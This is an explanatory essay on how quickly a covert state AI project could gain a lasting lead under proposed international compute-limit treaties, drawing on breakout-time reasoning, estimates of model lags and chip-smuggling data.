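# How fast could secret AI training produce a lasting strategic lead?

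## What exactly is being estimated?

Developers build modern AI systems by training neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training tunes those numbers using enormous amounts of data. Researchers measure the size of this computation in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations the computers perform. Training systems near the frontier, meaning the most capable AI at a given time, has taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP. An ordinary computer would take far too long to do this much arithmetic, so developers buy thousands of specialised chips and run them together in data centres.

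Some researchers want states to agree to limit AI development. Some fear that AI will escape human control, while others fear a violent shift in the balance of power or new kinds of weapons. Every such proposal faces the objection that a state could sign the agreement and continue in secret. A covert project here means AI development that one party hides from the others in breach of the agreement. The estimate compares how many months such a project would need to gain a lead that matters with how many months the other parties would need to notice and act.

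### Why the proposals start with chips

Training takes data, skilled people, good methods and computing power. Computing power is the easiest of these to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes limits on computing power as practical to verify because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development needs thousands of them. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual yardstick, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Only a few companies can design such chips, and only a few factories can make them. Scott Alexander's July 2026 essay *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists Nvidia and Huawei among the designers and TSMC, Intel and SMIC among the manufacturers, all within reach of the US or Chinese government.

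A training method, by contrast, can be carried in someone's head, which is the weakness of any limit on computing power. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training size would not pause AI development even if it were below the sizes in common use, because better data and algorithms would keep raising the capability gained from each operation. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of computing power yields. As long as it rises, a fixed limit in FLOP allows more capable systems every year.

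### Two proposed agreements

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work in the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dates from November 2025. It is strict because they think that artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might well mean human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that outlaws any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only approved methods. Runs below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted. Further training of an existing model, including any that predates the agreement, would be capped at 10²³ FLOP, because otherwise a state could keep improving the systems it already had. Even the highest threshold is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two near-frontier models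 of 2025. Scher and colleagues call their thresholds best guesses and chose them conservatively.

Nobody can count arithmetic operations from outside a building, so the draft pairs the FLOP limits with a limit on hardware. Any cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents (H100e) of computing power, meaning more than 16 H100s would provide, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at their full rated speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At half that speed, which is more realistic, they would need four years. But even at half speed they would pass the 10²³ cap on further training in about five months, so the hardware limit protects the 10²⁴ threshold much better than it protects the 10²³ cap.

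Better algorithms could undo all this, so the draft also prohibits research that advances general AI capabilities or endangers verification. Scher and colleagues think inspectors and intelligence services could police the ban partly because few people have the relevant skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting an offender's project. The halt could last for decades.

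"Plan A" is looser and in some ways more ambitious. It comes from *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's study of pause agreements, gives the timetable as a US–China deal in 2029, a pause in 2035 once AI has reached the level of top human experts, and a restart in 2040.

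According to Alexander, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and put nearly all of them in data centres that the other side may audit. They would also set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it at the same time and rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, gave more of the terms in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Data centres that serve customers would keep their privacy, while those that train new models would publish logs of their activity. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the tuned numbers that make up a finished system. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power that the other had built since signing, either through kill switches in the chips or because the new data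 centres stood in third countries.

According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that auditors would find 98.5% of existing chips and that a covert project running on the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

A covert project would face a different task under each ceiling. Under the MIRI draft, the lawful frontier stays roughly fixed, so any secret progress past the limit puts the covert project ahead of everyone who complies. Under Plan A, the lawful frontier keeps advancing until the pause of 2035, using far more hardware than anyone could hide, and a covert project would have to advance faster to gain a lead. Once the pause begins, that protection ends because the lawful frontier stops moving there too.

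### The margin

Three durations decide who is first. Time to lead runs from the start of the covert project until it has the lead in question. Detection time runs from the same start until the other parties have evidence they are willing to act on; a rumour or an odd satellite picture does not stop this clock. Response time runs from that evidence until some action stops the covert project or offsets it, for example by letting the others catch up. The margin is what remains:

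margin = time to lead − detection time − response time

Suppose a covert project needs 30 months to gain its lead. Its rivals obtain convincing evidence after 20 months, and their response needs another 6 months to take effect. The response ends the project in month 26, leaving a margin of 4 months before the project would have gained its lead. If the evidence had come in month 25, the response would have taken effect in month 31, one month too late.

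The subtraction is simple, but each term depends on a choice that people often leave unstated. Catching up with a rival takes less time than pulling far ahead, so any estimate of the time to lead has to specify which lead it means. The starting date is also hard to pin down, because a state that expects an agreement can set chips aside while that is still legal. Detection time depends on a government's willingness to risk a false accusation as well as on its satellites. A government that fears being wrong will wait for better evidence, and every month it waits reduces the margin.

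Nobody will know these durations exactly, either. In the example, the margin turns negative if detection takes longer than 24 months. If the chance of that is one in four, so is the cheater's chance of winning, even though the expected margin may still be well above zero. That risk is too high when nobody can reverse the resulting lead, so the parties need a margin that stays positive across nearly all plausible durations.

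The calculation also depends on the kind of cheating. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to check compliance, treats the search for covert projects as a separate task from checking what declared chips are doing. A state that misuses its declared data centres does so under inspection, but it has enormous computing power, so its time to lead is short. Kokotajlo gives this as a reason to prefer published logs to monthly audits, since a company can "go crazy" in the month between visits. With hidden chips, both the time to lead and the time to detection are longer, because the project is slow and there may be no inspectors on site to notice it.

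### Breakout time

The idea of breakout time comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a state would need, once it decided to build a bomb, to produce enough weapon-grade uranium or plutonium for one. The term became familiar during the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the 2015 agreement and at a year or more under it. The main aim of the agreement was to lengthen breakout time so that other governments would have time to notice and respond. International inspectors set their deadlines for detecting missing material by similar reasoning. Analysts often reserve "breakout" for rapid production at known facilities and call production at secret ones "sneak-out". A covert AI project more closely resembles sneak-out, but writers on AI tend to use "breakout" for both.

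Scher and colleagues discuss breakout time when they address an objection to their draft agreement. As long as AI chips exist, a country that flouted the agreement might reach superintelligence quickly and leave the others little time to intervene. If the coalition scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They still keep the hardware so that people can continue using present-day AI, and they rely on verification and political will to make up for the shorter breakout time. This trades time to lead against detection time and response time, though they do not quantify the trade.

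Finke applies similar reasoning to how much notice a member should have to give before it openly withdraws. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is starting to build the facilities for them. The members need to be free of the limit early enough to stay ahead of that state, so the notice period should be no longer than its construction takes. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around 4 months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build would take 12 months. Finke recommends 4 months' notice.

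The published quantity closest to the margin is the response window in Gan's model, which is the time the other side has to act. It equals the months that a lagging country, advancing in secret, would need to catch up with a leader that has paused, minus an implementation delay. The window shrinks as the pause goes on, because the follower's hardware keeps growing while the leader stands still. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and total computing power doubles every six months. It would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later. With the payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan assumes, voluntary cooperation is supportable only until month 18.9. Catching up is less than a durable lead, so these figures would understate the time to lead as defined above. The direction of change matters more than the figures, because a margin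 that is positive when a treaty is signed can run out even if the treaty's text never changes.

### What depends on the answer

If the margin is reliably positive, cheating is not worthwhile, because the covert project costs money, exposes the state to retaliation, and ends before it delivers anything. Each party can then stay in the agreement without trusting the other, because it expects to detect cheating in time. If the margin is negative or doubtful, cheating can become worthwhile, and even a state that would prefer mutual restraint may start a covert project for fear that its rival already has one. A similar worry appears in the nuclear literature. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a future in which AI makes bombs easier to build faster than it makes secret programmes easier to find, and a few more states try to build them as a result. This opportunism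 more than tripled the modelled ten-year risk in the scenario with the most powerful AI, but played no part in the scenario with limited AI.

Alexander calls a deal built on this principle "trustless". Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations of hardware, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the rules of evidence, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying. He adds that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, many of the necessary verification systems do not exist yet. The objection seems right, but a positive margin would still be a real gain, because it replaces trust in a rival's promises, which a state cannot test, with trust in a verification system whose monitoring devices it can test.

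A response also has to be credible. Finke assumes, pessimistically, that the parties cannot switch off one another's data centres and that a violator mainly risks its reputation. Under these assumptions, the response time might be unlimited, and early detection would achieve very little.

A short time to lead is not in itself an argument against an agreement. Kokotajlo observes that anyone who thinks a covert project could reach superintelligence in two years with a small fraction of the world's chips should also think that the big open projects could do it in a few months without an agreement. Assumptions that make cheating look more dangerous therefore also make an unrestrained race look more dangerous. The margin is still thin, but a government has to compare it with what would happen without an agreement, not with perfect safety.

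No agreement of this kind is in force, and nobody has observed a covert AI project under one. Scher and colleagues inferred in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities "likely don't exist today". Every figure for the margin therefore comes from a model with indirect inputs: counts of chips, trends in algorithmic efficiency, early measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, and the histories of secret weapons programmes. Gan states that the numbers in his model describe a scenario and are not estimates of national capabilities. Nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous, whereas nuclear analysts know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb requires.

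## How large must a lead be, and what would make it last?

A government worried about a covert project may have any of three kinds of lead in mind. A lead in capability means that one side's best AI system can do things the other side's best system cannot. This is the lead that benchmarks compare and that is measured in months of frontier progress. A lead in fielded power means that one side has turned its better AI into weapons, factories, cyber operations or income that the other cannot match. A decisive strategic advantage is far more than either. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, 2016) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which requires advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", whether or not the holder uses them.

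How large a lead must be depends on whether it is measured in capability, fielded power or decisive advantage, because the capability lead comes first. A covert project could be ahead in capability for a year before its state had fielded any power from it, and that power might never grow into a decisive advantage. Anyone who mainly fears that AI will escape human control can measure only the capability lead, because a secret system that its makers cannot control is dangerous whether or not it would help them against a rival army.

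### Thirty years of progress

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, estimated how large a decisive lead must be. He assumed a "soft takeoff", in which AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster, and many projects compete throughout. To measure advantage, he borrowed the Elo rating from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He argued that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have had at least a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. Only a shortage of ammunition would limit newer planes in a dogfight against planes 30 years older. By this reasoning, if a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough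 in a world that changes 10 to 100 times faster.

One of Kokotajlo's examples pits the Germany of 1939 against the world of 1910, but that Germany depended on trade and supplies that the world of 1910 could not have provided. The analogy to AI is also imperfect because Germany's 30-year lead covers everything an industrial state knows how to build. A project that is a year ahead in AI is not a year ahead in shipbuilding until its AI has done a great deal of work on ships.

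Nobody gained a 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution, although England tried to keep its machines from spreading abroad. Kokotajlo attributed this to leaks, arguing that spies and entrepreneurs could copy from a whole economy, while an AI project has to guard only its own ideas, and only for a few years. In his simple model, each project discovers ideas, either publishes or hoards them, and can use its own hoard plus everything public. The project with the largest hoard is ahead of every other project, even if the rest of the world together discovers far more. He expected research to speed up much more than leaks would, so he thought the leader could stay ahead. He gave at least a 30% chance that some project would be able to take a decisive advantage.

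Kokotajlo later explained in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that this confused leads in ideas with leads in calendar time. If a project has 90 ideas that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival finds 30 ideas a year, the rival is three years behind. Once research goes ten times as fast, the same 90 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind the first. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, which represents published research, the time gap shrinks. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

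Kokotajlo still thinks that a 30-year lead was enough in the industrial era, and that a decisive advantage is possible if, say, 30% of the important research happens inside one company. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose picture of the future Kokotajlo had borrowed, finds such an advantage plausible for a major power, which is the relevant case for a treaty between states, but not for a smaller body such as a company.

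An agreement changes how much new public research is available. The MIRI draft outlaws capability research everywhere, so a covert project would have to make nearly all its progress itself, and its rivals would have little new public research to help them catch up. Under Plan A, companies publish their methods, which speeds up everyone's progress, including the covert project's. Its secret ideas would be a small part of what it knows, so a lead would be hard to build.

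The correction also shows why it makes sense to count a lead in months of progress at the pace before the agreement. These months measure an amount of progress, as the 90 ideas do. The time the others need to make it up depends on how fast they are moving when they start.

### From a better model to real power

Many people in national security doubt that a better model is worth much by itself. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures for *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, and those figures often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told them that a feast is no use to someone whose "jaw is wired shut". The paper compares this to electricity, which factories at first used only to replace their old central source of mechanical power.

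On this view, a short lead can go to waste. Armed forces that need years to buy equipment and learn to use it will lose a seven-month lead before they benefit from it. The problem is worse for a covert project, because putting the lead to use requires trials, new factories and thousands of users, all of which a secret programme has to avoid. Its government will therefore find it hard to use the lead widely while hiding it.

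Slow procurement also hurts the defender. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and depend on staying hidden. Before the last of them first deployed, sensing technology would be fifty years ahead of what planners expected that submarine to face at the end of its service life. Manufacturing the sensors and putting them in the sea would still take time, but it may well be quicker than replacing a submarine fleet.

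Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage much harder to achieve. In another 80,000 Hours interview, written up by Rodriguez, the two guests argue that no country can test a first strike or a malware campaign against the actual target, so it can hardly be confident of success. They think that even a first strike that was 95% effective would not change the stakes. Better AI does not help an attacker reach a command bunker 700 metres underground. The guests see cyberattacks on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons as perhaps the most plausible route, but the attacker would be risking its own cities on code it had never run against the real system.

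I therefore expect a capability lead to turn into power fastest in cyber operations and AI research, where the product is software. Anything that requires physical manufacturing takes longer, which gives rivals time to respond.

### How quickly leads shrink today

The available measurements of AI leads come from commercial competition. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed, which means customers can use them but never receive the weights. Other developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models that anyone can download. The research institute Epoch AI scores both kinds on its Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of model capability. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* series that the best open models since January had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points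 on the index. In an earlier comparison, Epoch AI found a gap of three months, or 7 points.

Estimates of the lag in months are less precise than they look. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag also varies with the task. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture, Epoch estimates that open models are about seven months behind.

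Cyber skills matter more here because a state could use them against a rival. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

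AISI does not assume that open models will repeat the jumps it saw in April 2026 from two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), provides some support for that caution. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, performed significantly below the newest closed models.

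Estimates for China as a whole are somewhat longer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's average lag of seven months behind the American frontier, because US companies often hold their best models back for months while Chinese ones tend to rush theirs out. CAISI's tests in April 2026 put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the newest figures, a gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 that might widen to nine as the United States restricts rented chips and American companies make their models harder to copy.

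I would put the present Chinese lag at six to nine months and be suspicious of much shorter estimates. Bloomberg Intelligence sees the lead almost vanishing, and its analyst in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) puts the best Chinese model just 3% behind on LiveBench, with 81.1 points against 83.4. But a few points near the top of a test can represent months of work. Public benchmarks may also understate the Chinese lag, since data in *How far behind are open models* suggest that they understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, compared with private ones.

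### What a secret model keeps from its rivals

These lags are short partly because followers learn from leaders. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the cyclist who rides in another's slipstream. Rivals learn which methods work from papers and blog posts. Researchers take unpublished methods with them when they change jobs, or accidentally reveal them at parties. Spies can steal methods or model weights, and stealing the weights closes the whole capability gap at once. Followers also save money by waiting, because the specialised data and practice environments that a leading company buys are often sold to others months later for much less.

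The most disputed channel is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a rival's stronger "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model on the answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from research into industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, but it can be done on a very large scale. According to ChinaTalk, a single campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges with an American model.

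Companies can make distillation harder without stopping it. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests a 90–99% cut in the data that distillers collect. But a programmer who uses the model still sees which files it edits and which tests it runs, and a rival can train its own model on those actions.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that distillation takes about 6.5 months off a US lead that would otherwise be about 13 months. The 13 months is what past trends suggest, given that the leading US companies have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones. IFP's evidence for the effect of distillation is scarce and includes DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its own R1 model. ChinaTalk, which also counts the other channels, thinks China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not draw on US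 progress at all. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, also separate home-grown from US-derived capability, because today's visible lag is a poor guide to what the follower could do alone.

Rivals cannot distill a secret model that nobody outside the project can query. They also cannot learn from published research about it, or buy its training data second-hand if the project makes its own. Staff movement mostly stops if the state can keep its researchers from leaving, though any of them could defect. Theft remains possible, but a thief must first know that there is something to steal, and a spy who can copy the weights has also discovered the project.

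So rivals would trail a secret leader by more than they trail a commercial one, and based on today's figures the gap could be about twice as large. But the commercial case doesn't show that a secret project could gain a lead in the first place. Today's leader has 16 times the follower's computing power, whereas a covert project would have a small fraction of its rivals'. The covert project could still learn from everything its rivals published.

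### The race after discovery

Suppose the others discover a project that is 12 months ahead. They drop the limits and resume at full speed, making one month of progress per month. The cheater has only its hidden chips and continues at a fifth of that speed. The gap shrinks by 0.8 months every month, so it closes in

12 / (1 − 0.2) = 15 months.

By then the rival has made 15 months of progress, and the cheater has added 3 to its original 12. The general rule is to divide the lead by the difference between the two speeds. Doubling the lead doubles the answer, but the cheater's speed can do far more than that:

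| Cheater's speed, as a share of the rival's full speed | Months until a 12-month lead closes |
|---|---|
| 0 (the others stop the project) | 12 |
| 0.2 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 60 |
| 1 or more | never |

The fifteen-month figure optimistically assumes that the rival starts at once. If the rival needs six months to reassemble its teams and restart training, the gap grows to 13.2 months in that time and takes another 16.5 months to close, for a total of 22.5 months from discovery. But a rival that knows something can be done, or steals part of the method, may go faster than the old full speed.

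The simple division stops working once AI systems do much of the research, because the project with the better systems then speeds itself up. Suppose that at every level of capability the cheater is still five times slower than the rival would be at that level, and that whoever first reaches some final level, such as superintelligence, wins for good. The outcome then depends on how much progress remains beyond the cheater's present position. The rival needs 12 months to reach that position. If the remaining progress would take the rival 2 months, it finishes after 14 months and loses to the cheater, which needs 10. If it would take the rival 4 months, the rival finishes after 16 months and wins, because the cheater needs 20. They tie if it would take the rival 3 months, a quarter of the time the rival needs to make up the lead.

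A cheater with a fifth of its rival's speed can therefore win without ever becoming faster, as long as it is discovered when little work remains. Self-accelerating research makes this more likely because it shortens the final part of the work, perhaps to a few months.

The cheater can also make its lead last by using it to disable the rival. If a cyberattack, sabotage or a threat of force cuts the rival to a fifth of its normal speed, both sides progress at the same rate and the 12-month gap never closes. This takes much less than world domination, since the targets are data centres and their power supplies, which are easier to damage than a nuclear arsenal. The rival could do the same, though, and once it knows where the covert project is, it has fewer sites to hit. The cheater also has to use its lead to produce a usable weapon before the 15 months are up.

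### Dry tinder

All of this assumes the cheater uses only its hidden chips. But a state that cheats will usually own declared data centres too, and if the agreement collapses, it can move its secret models and methods into them. If it can then match the rival's full speed, the rival never closes the 12-month gap, even without self-accelerating research or an attack.

Zvi's blog post *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* includes a broader form of this worry, raised by the researcher Tom Davidson, among the objections to the scenario. Plan A lets the world's stock of AI chips grow for years while it holds back the research that would use them to reach superintelligence. Davidson calls this stock "dry tinder" because its owners could quickly redirect it if the monitoring broke down. Kokotajlo accepts the point, and says in the interview written up by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that states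 that began racing again after a collapse might have ten or even a hundred times the computing power they would have had without the delay.

The extra chips partly protect an honest party. If that party could run at twice the old full speed while the cheater had only hidden chips, it would close a 12-month lead in less than seven months. If both sides use their enlarged stocks, the cheater may keep its lead, and everyone has less time to react.

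One remedy would be to limit the growth of computing power more tightly and rely less on limiting research. That would leave less hardware that could fuel rapid AI progress, but it would also give up some of the protection Plan A gets from the lawful frontier's much larger stock of hardware.

Plan A would let each side destroy what the other has built since the deal, partly by putting new data centres in third countries. Kokotajlo wants both sides to end up roughly where they were before the deal if it collapses. Zvi calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction". Kyle Corbitt, a critic he quotes, cannot see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada, especially if the reason is that the country is a "soft target" for the United States. Zvi does not think this is an especially hard part of the plan, as long as the economics work out.

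The timing worries me more than the Canadian voters do. The destruction has to happen before the owner can use the chips, and in a crisis each side would fear losing its data centres first. Destruction also can't restore everything. The methods and models developed since the signing survive, including the cheater's secret ones, as do the declared data centres that existed when the deal began.

The hidden chips also survive when each side destroys the other's new data centres. If auditors find 98.5% of the original stock, as Plan A estimates, up to 1.5% stays hidden. That share falls to about 0.15% of the world's total after the total has grown tenfold, then returns to about 1.5% once the new data centres are destroyed.

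## How much computing power could be kept hidden?

A state that means to cheat can set chips aside before the agreement takes effect, while that is still legal. It can also smuggle chips in from abroad, or make them and leave them out of its declarations. Or it can keep them where inspectors know about them and misreport how the chips are used.

Chips look easiest to hide before the first inventory, because inspectors have to build it from old records. According to Astral Codex Ten, most AI chips are in data centres the size of small cities, and Plan A's auditors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. These records identify the first buyer, but they may not help much once that buyer has resold the chips.

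The records are also less useful to one side when the other side keeps them. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, reported that China had not yet bought any of the American chips that Washington cleared for sale in late 2025. Beijing has apparently accepted shortages in order to build up domestic suppliers. If that policy succeeds, Chinese companies will hold the sales records for a growing part of China's chip stock. Chinese auditors would have the same problem with American records.

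Undeclared production is harder, because an agreement would put auditors inside the few factories that can make advanced AI chips. A secret factory would need machines that only a handful of companies sell, so a cheater would more plausibly understate the output of a known factory. Misusing declared data centres would require no hidden chips, but the cheater would have to defeat whatever monitoring is installed there.

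### Chips that got past export controls

Smuggling provides the best real-world evidence of how many chips can get past a government trying to control them. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock, a third of all the computing power in China, and about as much as the American company xAI had at the time.

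Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways, one based on chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other on chips reaching Chinese buyers. For the first, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which total almost 300,000 H100e. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of diversion is detected. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100e.

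At the Chinese end, they multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. They assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e. The final estimate combines both estimates.

The detection rate is the largest source of uncertainty on the export side, and Epoch AI has little evidence for estimating it. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%. Two cases also account for almost nine-tenths of the documented total, which would be about 30,000 H100e without them. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. In the other, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed had imported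 at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. Most of the allegations in the list remain unproven in court.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS simulated shell companies that re-export small lots and cloud companies that serve as fronts for bulk purchases. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

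Epoch AI's own figure for 2024 is 169,000 chips. The two numbers are close, but this is weaker support than it looks because Epoch AI took its seller-counting method from CNAS.

AI chip smuggling into China has grown quickly. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found smuggling only "to a limited extent". By Epoch AI's median estimates, smugglers moved the equivalent of 159,000 H100s in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. Public records show little of this. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, or enough to buy a few hundred H100s.

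### Smuggling a chip and hiding one

Running a covert project would be harder than smuggling chips into China. A smuggler's work ends with the sale, and selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise, and buyers can install the chips in an ordinary data centre and hire staff openly. A covert project would have to run its chips secretly for years, in a country that has promised to declare them and has admitted foreign inspectors.

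American enforcement has also been weak. CNAS calculates that smugglers' profit on three reported deals was probably more than twice what the responsible US agency spends on export enforcement in a year. Governments whose security depended on an agreement would presumably spend more on enforcing it. Smuggling under export controls therefore makes hiding chips look easier than it would be under a verified agreement.

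In other ways, the evidence from commercial smuggling makes hiding chips look harder than it would be for a government. Journalists found the grey market because dealers have to attract customers, and Epoch AI notes that purchases made entirely inside one organisation are much harder to detect. A government collecting chips for itself would not advertise, and it would control the police, the customs service and the local press. If a quarter of commercial smuggling comes to light, the share of a state programme that does could well be lower.

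Smuggled chips would also give a covert project a head start. They are already missing from the sellers' records, so when the agreement was signed, the United States would still have to find them. But they are scattered among many owners, and *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that a country's total computing power matters less than how much of it one developer can concentrate. A government would have to gather its 660,000 H100e from the companies using them, and those companies would notice.

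The smuggling estimates are therefore a fair guide to how many chips could be missing from the first inventory, but not to how many could still be running undetected five years later.

### What Plan A expects

The AI Futures Project estimates that under Plan A, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, so the project allows roughly a one-in-ten chance that the hidden share would be larger than 1.4%. The project assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently and that China begins a well-run diversion effort one year before the deal.

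Other figures are consistent with this range when compared with the world's total stock, although they seem to conflict with it at first. The scenario puts that stock at about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. The project's median estimate at publication was 1.5 million H100e, the covert project has about 500,000 in one branch of the scenario, and 1.5% of all chips escape the auditors in Alexander's summary.

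On that basis, 1.5 million H100e is 0.75% of the total, about the middle of the range, before any allowance for detection. The 500,000 in the scenario branch is 0.25%, towards the lower end. Alexander's "maximum possible defection" of 1.5% would be 3 million H100e, slightly above the top of the range. Treating his figure as the expected amount would double the median and give the covert project six times as much hardware as it has in the scenario.

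In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo said that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that could be declared. The remaining 1% is not an estimate of how much could be kept hidden, because much of it presumably belongs to universities and small companies with nothing to hide.

The smuggling record suggests that Plan A's range depends heavily on better enforcement. Epoch AI's percentages imply a world stock of about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the 480,000 smuggled that year were 2.2% of it. The same share in the year before a 2029 deal would be 4.4 million H100e. Even if investigators traced a quarter of them, 3.3 million would stay hidden, more than the 2.8 million at the top of Plan A's range. On the central estimate, then, today's enforcement would leave a hidden stock above Plan A's range, though the low end of Epoch AI's interval for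 2025, about 0.9%, would fall within it.

Hidden computing power is also hard to measure. Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggled chips runs from about 1.3% to 7.3% of the world's stock. The uncertainty about smuggling alone is several times larger than the total Plan A expects a cheater to hide. Governments with access to company records could make much better estimates than researchers working from newspapers and indictments, and Plan A would require them to. Friedman points out that Plan A seeks declarations and retrofits covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power, which an inventory with a 2% error could not confirm.

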